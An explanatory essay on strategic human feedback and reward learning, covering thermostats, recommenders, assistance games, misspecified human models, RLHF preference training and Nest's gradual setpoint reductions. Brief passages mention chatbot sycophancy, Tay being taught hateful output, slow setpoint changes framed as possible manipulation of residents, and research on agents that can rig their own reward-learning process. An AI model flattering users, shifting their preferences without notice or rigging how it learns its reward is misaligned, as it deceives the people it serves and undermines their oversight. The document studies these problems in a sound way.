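In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this by changing what the AI was learning. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other people would make in a later session. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted low offers, because they would have been paid for accepting and the AI would have learned to accept low offers from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers took this as a sign that participants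 were relying more on intuition than on calculation.

That is a reasonable reading, but people could also reject the offers after careful thought because they want machines to refuse unfair deals. The results count against the idea that people training an AI mainly try to maximize their own earnings. They also make it risky to correct for strategic behaviour by assuming that people have calculated the best input. A thermostat designed on the assumption that everyone knows its quarter-way rule would treat an input of 26 °C as a preference for 20 °C, which would be wrong for anyone who had turned the dial up on impulse.

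### Honest teaching and gaming

Many strategic users are trying to help the system, which is a reason not to discard their data. One participant in the music study disliked a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm if you want it to work," the participant explained. The thumbs-up misrepresented the participant's opinion of the song but was fair evidence of the kind of music they wanted. The resident who enters 26 °C to get a schedule of 20 °C is doing much the same thing.

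We can call this honest teaching, because the person wants the system to learn what they really want. Gaming means trying to give the system a false idea of what they want in order to benefit from its mistake. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would mind if the system knew exactly what they were doing and why. The resident with the thermostat would welcome this, since they could then just enter 20 °C.

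Suppose an electricity company rewards a household for using less power than usual on a hot afternoon, and defines "usual" as the average of the previous five afternoons. The household normally uses 2 kilowatt-hours, but it runs the air conditioning hard enough to use 4 on each of those five days. On the sixth it goes back to 2 and is paid for saving 2 kilowatt-hours, even though it used its normal amount. If electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 10 kilowatt-hours cost $2, so the household profits if the reward is more than $1 per kilowatt-hour. This household would not want the company to know what it was doing. A thermostat that learned from those five afternoons would also wrongly infer that the residents liked a very cold house.

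Both residents strategically exaggerate their signals, but the consequences differ because only one resident's aims conflict with the company's. The thermostat's manufacturer and its customer both want a comfortable schedule, whereas the electricity company loses whatever the household gains by inflating its usual consumption.

Some behaviour fits neither description. One person in the music study pressed "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, so that YouTube would offer more variety and not know exactly what they wanted. They were hiding their preferences, but to get better recommendations rather than to take anything from the platform. Cen and colleagues suggest that people might do this because the platform has no model that fits them, cannot see a change in their circumstances, or overreacts to a single click. The Nest owner whose pregnant daughter came to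 stay had the second of these problems, and the man who limited his changes was trying to avoid the third.

In these cases, the fault lies at least partly with the learner. Cen and colleagues recommend designing algorithms that give people no reason to act strategically. Of the three thermostats above, the one that copies its input comes closest to this, because a resident who wants 20 °C can enter 20 °C. However, it also copies every temporary change.

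Honest teaching becomes harder to identify when several people share a learner. Suppose the quarter-way thermostat is at 20 °C, and one partner wants 19 °C while the other wants 21 °C. The first enters 16 °C, which brings the schedule to 19 °C. The second must then enter 27 °C to bring it to 21 °C, and the first responds with 13 °C. Each enters the number that will produce the temperature they want, and neither is lying in any important sense. But if the entries are read as preferences, the household appears to want both 13 °C and 27 °C, although the partners disagree by only two degrees.

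### Recommenders and chatbots that learn from everyone

A person who trains a public chatbot can affect strangers as well as their own household. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Within 16 hours, users had deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft had to shut down the account. Tay's trainers, like the people who rejected unfair offers to benefit others, wanted to influence how a machine would treat someone else. People with this aim can therefore teach a system harmful behavior as well as fair behavior.

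One person's feedback is usually a tiny part of a large language model's training data, so someone interested only in their own results has little reason to give it strategically. They have more reason to do so if the assistant remembers earlier conversations, because what they say now can affect the answers they get later. For instance, they might avoid asking a casual question about an illness if they expect the assistant to keep bringing it up. Participants in the music study gave a similar reason for using private browsing.

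So far, the evidence mostly concerns what people believe about chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users had noticed about chatbots that flatter people or agree too readily. Some users blamed the human evaluators who reward agreeable answers during training. Others thought that everyone who used ChatGPT helped shape its behaviour, and that it would change if people began to value accuracy more than agreement. People need some belief like this to act strategically, but having it doesn't mean they rate answers differently. Some users responded by no longer using AI for emotional matters, which removes their conversations from the data instead of changing what they contain.

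People also try to keep their data out of training. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws on social media comments about harms from AI. One person was trying to stop a platform from using their messages to train its AI, and the platform wanted screenshots showing that its models already had their personal information. Another had started keeping a dated record of privacy settings to see whether updates changed them. A third had seen artists putting "anti-AI filters" on their work. Because the comments were collected as examples of harm, they don't show how common any of this is.

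Withholding data can mislead a learner even if nobody alters the data it receives. Suppose 30 of 100 users dislike flattering answers, and 20 of those 30 opt out of training while everyone else stays in and gives honest feedback. The developer will receive data from 80 people, of whom 10 dislike flattery, so the share will appear to be 12.5% instead of 30%. More feedback from the same 80 people would not correct the error.

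## Reward learning that treats the user as a teacher

The resident who enters 26 °C to get a schedule of 20 °C is trying to help the thermostat learn. A thermostat designed to assume that users teach in this way could interpret the entry correctly, but it would then infer the wrong preference for a neighbour who enters 26 °C because they like a hot room. Designers of reward learning therefore need to know when teaching is worth the effort for a person, and what happens when the learner's assumption about whether someone is teaching is wrong.

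### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning learns a reward function by watching what people do, and usually assumes that they act as they would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this assumption rules out a lot of useful teaching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

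They proposed treating the person and the machine as partners in what researchers now call an assistance game:

1. Chance draws the person's preferences, written θ. Both players know how likely each possible θ is, but only the person sees the result.
2. In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

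The person and the machine receive the same reward, so the person has an incentive to reveal θ and the machine has an incentive to learn it. The designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ. To follow such a strategy, the person has to keep track of what the machine believes.

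### An evening in two rooms

The following heating example uses the numbers from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example about making paperclips and staples. A resident uses a study and a living room. An hour of warmth is worth θ in the study and 1 − θ in the living room, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. This evening the resident can heat one room for two hours or each room for one. The controller then takes over for the rest of the month, and can supply 90 hours of warmth to one room or 50 hours to each.

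Suppose θ is 0.49, so the resident very slightly prefers the living room. Without the controller, the resident's best choice would be to heat the living room for both hours. A controller that assumes the resident chooses this way will conclude from those two hours that θ is between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, a strong preference for the living room, so it supplies all 90 hours there.

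| Resident's choice tonight | Value tonight | Controller's response | Value of the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours in the living room | 1.02 | 90 hours in the living room | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One hour in each room | 1.00 | 50 hours in each room | 50 | 51 |

The resident gives up 0.02 tonight and gains 4.1 over the rest of the month. Heating both rooms yields 51 in total, whatever θ is, while heating the preferred room yields 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. Teaching is therefore better for the resident whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A resident who ignored the controller would heat both rooms only if θ were exactly 0.5.

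Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger problem, in which a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then acts alone. In an expert demonstration, the person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstration was designed to teach, the person also visited the other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. The simulated teachers knew exactly how the robot would interpret their demonstrations, so the result shows how much teaching can achieve, but not how well real people teach.

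### When the learner is wrong about teaching

A learner can mistake teaching for ordinary behaviour, or the reverse. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake does more damage. In their terms, a literal person does what is best in itself, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to teach. A literal learner assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes the person is teaching.

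In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one in three. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, lowers it to zero, because such a person would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

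The same reasoning applies to silence. Suppose that residents who dislike a setting override it half the time. After one silent evening, a literal controller that began at even odds would put the chance of dislike at one in three. A pedagogic controller would rule out dislike, because it assumes that an unhappy resident would have overridden the setting. People in the field studies often put up with temperatures they disliked, so this would be a bad mistake.

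Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where both players share a payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic learner
2. pedagogic person, literal learner
3. literal person, literal learner
4. literal person, pedagogic learner

The proof takes three steps. The pedagogic learner is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal learner. With a literal learner, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. The literal learner is the best response to a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic learner. Misreading ordinary behaviour as a lesson is therefore never better than misreading a lesson as ordinary behaviour.

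They then tested the four pairs on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Participants moved around small grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, so the learner had to choose among eight possible rewards. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points a second person scored after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach.

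As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with literal people than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic learner when people were trying to teach, though not significantly. The proof can't explain this result because it assumes that the learner's model of a teacher is correct.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone told to teach did so in the way the model predicts. The literal model better described 89.7% of people in the literal group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70% share, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pedagogic learner would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also have departed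 from the model in ways nobody has identified.

A more accurate model of behaviour might not solve this. Milli and Dragan replaced the pedagogic learner's model with a mixture that predicted people's moves much better, but the learner's inferences did not improve. They also constructed a case in which better prediction makes inference worse. It has two kinds of people and three actions, two of which are each taken by only one kind of person. Those two actions identify the person's kind whatever probability the model gives them, so predicting them better does not improve the inference. A model can gain most of its accuracy on those two actions while being wrong about the third, which is the only one that needs interpreting because both kinds take it.

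### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone who has just moved house may not know whether they sleep better at 17 or 19 °C, so they can't teach a thermostat which to choose. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a machine could help such a person. A multi-armed bandit problem involves choosing repeatedly among options whose average payoffs are unknown, like a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, the person asks for an option, the machine provides either that option or a different one, and only the person sees the payoff.

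If a person already knows the best option and only occasionally asks for a different one, the machine can supply whichever option they have requested most often. On average, it will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the interaction lasts. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose a new resident knows that 17 °C is acceptable, tries 19 °C once and sleeps badly because of street noise. They go back to requesting 17 °C, the controller supplies it because it is the most frequent request, and neither tries 19 °C again. Chan and colleagues proved that a person and a machine can get stuck on the worse option in this way.

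They then simulated five kinds of learner over 50 rounds with four options. Help designed for someone who already knew what they wanted left four of the five worse off than no help. One common type of learner usually picks whatever has worked best so far and occasionally experiments. For this type, help based on the correct model of the learner added 2.1 successful rounds out of 50, while help based on the wrong model led to 4.0 fewer.

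The easiest learner to help was one that does badly alone. It repeats an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one, so it never settles. But the machine can infer from each request exactly how the last round went, and so learn on the person's behalf. With help, this learner's total shortfall against the best option was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. Such a controller would be ideal for a resident who changed the setting after every bad night and only then, but it would struggle to help one who tolerated bad nights, however well they knew their own tastes. Chan and colleagues had no data from real people, so we don't know which of their simulated learners a typical resident resembles.

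### How far a wrong model can mislead

No designer will have a perfect human model, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. The kind of error seems to matter more than how irrational people are. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 simulation study, found that treating everyone as noisily rational harmed reward inference far more than irrationality the learner knew about. For example, a short-sighted person who takes a small nearby reward may not have seen a larger one further off, but a learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that they don't want the larger one much.

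Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions can vary continuously, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner observed, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

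The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. It can hold only if an action that becomes less attractive as some want grows stronger never becomes more attractive again. If the condition holds for both the person and the model, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

*D* measures how far the person's choices differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person meets, and *c* measures how sharply an action's probability peaks as the reward varies. Halving the model's error *D* halves the limit on the reward error.

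Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Someone who is slightly cold may leave the thermostat alone, someone colder may turn it up, and someone colder still may leave it alone and go to bed with a hot-water bottle. As people want warmth more, they become less likely to leave the thermostat alone, and then more likely again.

Hong and colleagues also collected play from 10 people in the game Lunar Lander. As they moved the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards how these people really played, the error in the learned reward shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but they only tried models directly between those two, and a designer's model may be wrong in other ways.

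Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which modeling errors still let the learner identify the best course of action. A learner using the noisy-choice model can do so only if the person is more likely to take the best action than any other in every situation. A wrong value of β, the number that measures how reliably people choose, does no harm by this standard. But this result assumes unlimited data, in which case a wrong β only scales all the inferred values up or down. With a few evenings of data, a wrong β makes the learner overconfident, which fits the finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful.

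Even an error that only rescales the inferred values can matter when a controller heats a house. Choices reveal only the product of β and value, so a designer who assumes β = 3 when it is really 1 will infer comfort values a third of the right size. If the controller then weighs comfort against a fuel bill in dollars, it will keep the house too cold.

Wrong assumptions about how much people care about the future, or about what their actions do, are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any such mistake, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is roughly correct. On their scale from 0 to 1, they can't guarantee that the inferred reward's error is below 0.5, and a reward with an error of 0.5 has almost nothing to do with the true one.

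An artificial example shows how a tiny error can do this. Suppose a learner assumes that people value tomorrow's dollar at 99 cents today. It considers whether a resident's reward includes a bonus that pays $1,000 for a warm room tonight and takes back $1,010.10 tomorrow. At 99 cents, the two amounts cancel, so the learner's model predicts that the bonus has no effect on behaviour, and the learner can't tell whether the resident has it. If the true figure is 98 cents, the repayment is worth only $989.90 today, so the bonus is worth about $10 a night, which could easily outweigh everything else the resident wants.

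Nobody's comfort works like that, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such rewards might restore some guarantees. Hong and colleagues reach different conclusions largely because they assume that only one reward fits the data. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between rewards, since rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for a warm room are very close but lead to opposite actions. For a thermostat that estimates a single preferred temperature, Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. But a learner can exclude rewards safely only if the true one remains, and assuming a single preferred temperature excludes the true reward of anyone who wants a warmer room when ill.

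Teaching creates the kind of error that concerns Skalse and Abate. A resident who enters 26 °C to get 20 °C expects the entry to change tomorrow's schedule. If the learner's model of the house leaves out its own updates, it is wrong about what the entry does. The same mismatch between learner and resident arises when the resident believes Kempton's valve theory, although in that case it is the resident who is wrong about the heating.

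### Training people to fit the model

A designer could instead try to change how people respond. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program both players in an assistance game, but suggested that their theory might help train better teachers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues trained people to give answers that fit a learner's model of how people answer. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.

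Participants learned a simple driving game and then compared short clips of play. Most learners assume that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. Another model assumes that they judge by regret, meaning how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available. The two can disagree. Measured by points, a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one, but measured by regret, buying either was a mistake. The researchers tried to move people towards each model:

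| Intervention | People per group | Effect when aiming for points | Effect when aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Closer fit (p < 0.01) | Closer fit (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Closer fit (p < 0.01) | Closer fit (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Closer fit (p < 0.01) | No clear difference |
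| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly closer fit (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Showing people the number is impractical outside an experiment, because the designer would already have to know the reward. Training was the strongest practical method, but training people to count points produced worse learned rewards than no training, even though their answers fitted the model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that training in regret failed to carry over to a new game because calculating it tired people out, and participants reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" shifted people's answers significantly towards regret, although the researchers had designed the question for a different model.

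The main objection is that a closer fit may mean only that people have stopped reporting part of what they want. In these experiments the researchers taught everyone what each outcome was worth, so they could check the learned reward against the right answer, which nobody can do in a home. A resident trained to rate each evening's comfort might stop taking the fuel bill into account, and the learned reward would then fit the ratings better but capture less of what the resident wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly accept this, writing that feedback reflects the interface as well as the preference, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey.

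The best defence of training users is that no question is neutral. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" have to pick their own standard, and different people will pick different ones. It is also hard to object to telling residents that a higher thermostat setting won't heat the house faster, because this corrects a belief about the machine and leaves them free to ask for any temperature. Training them in what to care about when they answer is much riskier.

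### Newer models of people who adapt

Recent work has made assistance games far larger, sometimes by simplifying the model of the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards, where most earlier studies had ten or fewer. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes that a person's actions depend on their goal and the current situation, but not on the history of the interaction. A person modeled this way can't explain something differently after a misunderstanding unless the misunderstanding has visibly changed their surroundings.

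In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person still chooses actions in light of what the robot currently believes, and the robot interprets each action by considering what the person would have done with other goals. Both start with the same knowledge of which goals are likely. These assumptions demand a lot of residents, given that Nest owners struggled to work out what their thermostats had learned. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds, and proves fundamental limits on learning the best assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting.

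Users can also adapt physically. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) simulates users of assistive devices whose movements change as they get used to the equipment. It cites a finding that people and exoskeletons (powered frames worn on the body) settle into a stable pattern after about 330 minutes. A learner that models this change can avoid mistaking a beginner's clumsiness for a preference.

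Models in which both sides adapt are still uncommon. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found no adaptation in 23 of them. Only the AI adapted in 8, only the person in 12, and both in 7.

### The assistance game in a shared house

The assistance game assumes that the machine serves one person. Suppose two partners share the house with the study and the living room. One has a θ of 0.8 and prefers the study, and the other has a θ of 0.2 and prefers the living room. The first controls the heating four evenings out of five, so the log shows the study heated 80% of the time. A controller that attributes the whole log to one person will heat the study for 90 hours, which is worth 72 to the first partner and 18 to the second, for a total of 90. Heating each room for 50 hours would be worth 50 to each partner, for a total of 100.

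Identifying who made each choice would fix that mistake but create another problem. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a machine that tries to maximize the total payoff of several people, who may then mislead it to get a bigger share. For example, partners who want 19 and 21 °C could mislead the quarter-way thermostat by entering more extreme temperatures.

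Fickinger and colleagues explored how far having to live with a bad choice discourages people from exaggerating. If the partner who wants 21 °C has to sit through an evening at 27 °C to get it, and minds that as much as four evenings at 19 °C, then exaggerating is worthwhile only if the schedule will last more than four evenings. Most schedules last longer, and someone who can enter 27 °C from a phone while out avoids the hot evening.

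The game also assumes that the person knows the reward. This leaves out people who are still learning their own tastes and people who set the temperature for someone else. The man in the British heating study who adjusted the thermostat mostly for his partner could teach it only his guess about her comfort.

Finally, teaching works only if the person knows how the machine will interpret the lesson. Suppose a resident living alone has θ = 0.6. Their best choice is to heat the study for both hours, after which the controller supplies 90 hours there, for a total of 55.2. But they believe the controller will never heat a room it hasn't seen in use, so they heat each room for an hour. The controller infers that they value the rooms about equally and supplies 50 hours to each, for a total of 51, so the resident would have been better off not trying to teach.

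## When the preference itself changes

In the assistance game, a person's preferences are drawn at random at the start and never change. Real preferences can change, and a machine can change them. If a thermostat keeps a house cool all winter and the resident comes to like it that way, the thermostat has altered the preference it was supposed to learn.

### Comfort and what people are used to

Engineers have long calculated comfort from the body's heat balance. The calculation uses air temperature, thermal radiation, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity, but not past experience. By this calculation, two people who dress alike and do the same work should be comfortable at the same temperature, even if one has just moved from Singapore to Scotland.

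The main alternative is the adaptive model, in which comfort also depends on experience and expectations. In *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*, de Dear and Brager (1998) tested this model with about 21,000 observations they assembled from 160 office buildings on four continents. Each paired a person's rating of how warm they felt with measurements of the conditions around them.

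In buildings that people cooled by opening windows, the most comfortable indoor temperature rose with the temperature outside. The formula in de Dear and Brager (2002), *Thermal comfort in naturally ventilated buildings*, is

comfort temperature = 0.31 × average outdoor temperature for the month + 17.8 °C

In 2004, ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, added a model to its comfort standard that relates the indoor temperature people find most comfortable to the average outdoor temperature that month. According to the model, people should be most comfortable at 20.9 °C indoors when the month averages 10 °C outside, and at 27.1 °C when it averages 30 °C.

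Part of this pattern involves no change in what people want. People in warm offices wear lighter clothes and have more air moving around them, which explained about half of the effect in the buildings with opening windows. De Dear and Brager attributed the other half to expectation, meaning that people who expect a warm office mind it less. They inferred this by elimination, because laboratory experiments had given them reason to rule out bodily acclimatization. In some of those experiments, winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom and long-term residents of the tropics controlled the temperature of a chamber one at a time, and all three groups chose roughly the same temperature.

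The laboratory results cast some doubt on the idea that people come to prefer the temperature they live in. An office worker in Bangkok may be content at 27 °C because offices there are usually warm, yet choose the same temperature as a winter swimmer would when allowed to control the temperature of a private chamber. Similarly, a resident who has stopped minding 19 °C might still pick 21 °C on a new thermostat with no saved settings.

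Parkinson, de Dear and Brager (2020), in *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model*, repeated the analysis with 60,321 office records and found a similar slope of 0.28 for buildings with windows that open. They also found that occupants generally felt neither warm nor cool at close to their building's average indoor temperature, even in air-conditioned buildings. Depending on the type of building, the indoor average accounted for 96% to 98% of the variation between buildings, compared with 31% to 53% for the outdoor average.

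Those percentages are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. The researchers estimated each building's neutral temperature by fitting a straight line to how warm people felt at different temperatures. Such a line passes through the average of its data, so if occupants feel about right on average, their estimated neutral temperature must be near the building's average temperature. The result therefore means that people felt about right on average in both cool and warm buildings. They may have adapted, but some may also have set the temperature to suit themselves. The study compared different people in different buildings and did not follow the same people as their building became cooler.

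People do not adapt to everything. Parkinson and colleagues report that the US government ran many of its offices well below the best summer temperature, and that 61% of their occupants felt too cold. In the earlier data, many buildings with windows that open reached about 30 °C indoors when the outdoor average was above 23 °C, and their occupants felt slightly too warm on average.

None of this shows that people in heated homes will adapt to a lower setpoint. The data came from offices, and most of those with windows that open were studied in summer. De Dear and Brager explain that ASHRAE's version does not apply while the heating is on, or in months that average below 10 °C outside. The formula also doesn't show whether a resident would need a week or a year to get used to 19 °C.

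Data from American homes show little change in comfort temperature over time. In *Long-term trends in connected thermostat performance*, Meier, Daken and Rainer studied data that thermostat companies submit to the US government every six months. They defined a home's winter comfort temperature as the indoor temperature it exceeded only a tenth of the time on heating days. Among two companies' customers, the average stayed at roughly 21.6 °C for three and a half years. Winter and summer comfort temperatures differed by less than 0.8 °C, whereas the adaptive formula predicts a difference of 4.7 °C between months averaging 10 and 25 °C outside. But the companies drew a new sample of homes each time, so some households' comfort temperatures could have risen and others fallen without changing the average.

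### Nest's Seasonal Savings

Nest has tried lowering temperatures gradually in thousands of homes. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes an optional feature that lowers the temperatures in a household's heating schedule over two to three weeks. It starts with the largest reductions, at night, and later makes smaller ones in the mornings and evenings. If someone changes the temperature, the thermostat learns from the change and may slow or stop the reductions. According to *The Uniform Methods Project*, a protocol for evaluating smart thermostats, many manufacturers now offer similar programmes.

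In Nest's trial in March 2013, 368 thermostats completed the programme, and their schedules fell by an average of 1.5 °F (0.8 °C). The schedules fell by 0.97 °F on the 106 thermostats that people adjusted during the programme, and by 1.74 °F on the rest. Nest Labs estimated that the adjustments reduced the savings by about a quarter. Twenty-two people stopped the programme early, but only two of them went back to their old schedule.

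A week after the trial, 80% of 183 survey respondents said they had kept the new schedule, and 9% found it less comfortable. The participants were beta testers, who may be more tolerant of experiments than other customers. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A*, a filing by a Californian gas utility, cites Nest's results from Massachusetts in the winter of 2015, where 54% of eligible thermostats completed the programme and participants' setpoints fell by an average of 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

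Nest Labs estimated savings of 5% to 10% from its 2013 trial, but outside evaluators found slightly less. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) analysed data from a British study in which Nest offered the feature to about 10,000 homes and compared them with similar homes that did not get the offer. The offer cut gas use for heating by 3.8%. Since 85% of eligible households accepted, this implies a saving of about 4.5% for those that used the feature. Nest commissioned the evaluation, and the two groups of homes may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

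Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned thermostats to an offer group or a control group. In the winter of 2016–17, the evaluators compared 9,144 thermostats in the offer group with 6,024 controls. They estimated that heating systems ran 4.75% less in homes that accepted, where the average setpoint fell by 0.69 °F (about 0.4 °C). The savings had not faded by the end of the heating season, but the evaluators did not yet know whether they would last into the next one. In summer, the feature reduced cooling by only 0.8%.

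Many people noticed the temperature changes, although the feature was based on the theory that changes so small would go unnoticed. Among 194 winter participants who remembered turning the feature on, 55% noticed a change in temperature, a third felt less comfortable, and 58% overrode some or all of the new settings. Even so, Nest reported that fewer than 5% of all participants dropped out, counting anyone who restored their original schedule as a dropout. The survey percentages are rough because only about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

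These results don't show whether anyone's preference changed. Both evaluations were designed mainly to measure energy savings. A lower setpoint in spring could mean that people had come to like cooler rooms, had never noticed the difference, or were putting up with it to save money. Only 8% of the winter participants surveyed said the feature had made their home more comfortable. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by clearing the schedules at the end of winter and seeing what temperatures people chose from scratch.

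### Lowering the temperature too slowly for an override

How fast a controller lowers the temperature can determine whether a resident objects. Suppose a resident is most comfortable at 21 °C, and the room is at 21 °C. The controller lowers the setpoint by *d* at the start of each week. By the end of the week, the resident's comfort temperature has closed a tenth of the gap between itself and the room. If the gap ever exceeds 1 °C, the resident overrides the setting. Just after each reduction,

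gap = 0.9 × last week's gap + *d*

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap when the setpoint falls 0.2 °C a week | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Gap when the setpoint falls 0.05 °C a week | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

If the setpoint drops by 0.2 °C a week, the resident overrides it in week seven, at 19.6 °C. If it drops by 0.05 °C a week, it never falls more than half a degree below the resident's comfort temperature, because once the gap is that large, the comfort temperature falls as fast as the setpoint. The setpoint reaches 19.6 °C in week 28 without an override, when the comfort temperature is about 20.1 °C. The same person therefore objects to 19.6 °C in one log and apparently accepts it in the other.

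Lowering the temperature slowly does not necessarily reduce the total discomfort. Suppose we measure discomfort by the size of the gap and add it up week by week. Each reduction creates a gap that shrinks by a tenth every week, so its total is ten times the original reduction. Lowering the room by 1.4 °C therefore causes 14 degree-weeks of discomfort at any speed, as long as the resident never intervenes. The slow reduction spreads this discomfort out so that it never triggers an override. Mozer and colleagues ignored gaps of up to a degree when they measured discomfort in their heating simulations, so by their measure the slow reduction would have caused none.

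The rate of adaptation and the 1 °C limit in this example are invented, and the rule could not hold forever, because it implies that after two years of reductions the resident would be comfortable at about 16 °C. It also implies that nobody would override a reduction of 0.4 °C, the average in Oregon, however sudden. Most of the participants surveyed there did override at least one setting, so either they tolerated less than 1 °C or some of their settings fell much further than the average.

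### Was the resident served, saved money or manipulated?

The resident in the slow reduction certainly saves money. In Oregon, Nest estimated that lowering the setpoint by 1 °F reduced heating by 6.4% to 6.7%, or about 12% per degree Celsius. A house at 19.6 °C would therefore need about a sixth less heating than one at 21 °C. Seasonal Savings itself saves less, and Park estimates the savings at £18 to £27 a year for medium and larger British homes.

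Whether this serves the resident depends on what they wanted from the thermostat. Among the winter participants in Oregon, 82% named saving energy as a main reason for joining and 81% named lower bills, but only 24% named comfort. Some people may want help keeping to a plan. In the California trials, residents programmed energy-saving schedules but kept overriding them, and they might have welcomed a more gradual reduction.

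A resident can benefit from a change and still have been manipulated. In the example, the slow reduction works because it never prompts the resident to consider the temperature and object. Consent makes a difference, because someone who turned the feature on, understands what it does and can stop it has chosen to be influenced. We can use much the same test as for gaming and ask whether the thermostat's method would still work if the resident knew about it.

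Seasonal Savings does fairly well on this test, because Nest asks permission and people can override the changes. But more than a fifth of the participants surveyed in Oregon did not remember turning it on. Energy Trust of Oregon suggests that a partner or housemate may have turned it on without telling some of them. Anyone in that position had a thermostat that, as Park describes, made reductions when they were unlikely to notice. Nest also had a financial interest in enrolling people, because Energy Trust paid it for each participant.

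The resident's approval afterwards cannot settle the matter. By week 28, they might honestly say the cooler house is fine. But if the thermostat had raised the temperature in equally small steps, they might have been just as satisfied with a hotter house and a bigger bill.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that pursue a reward while still learning what it is. Such an agent may be able to affect the lesson. They define a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each possible reward, based on everything the agent has done and observed. They then define two properties:

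- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of actions cannot change the average of the rewards it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise it is riggable.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter. Its actions can reveal those facts but not change them.

For an uninfluenceable process,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

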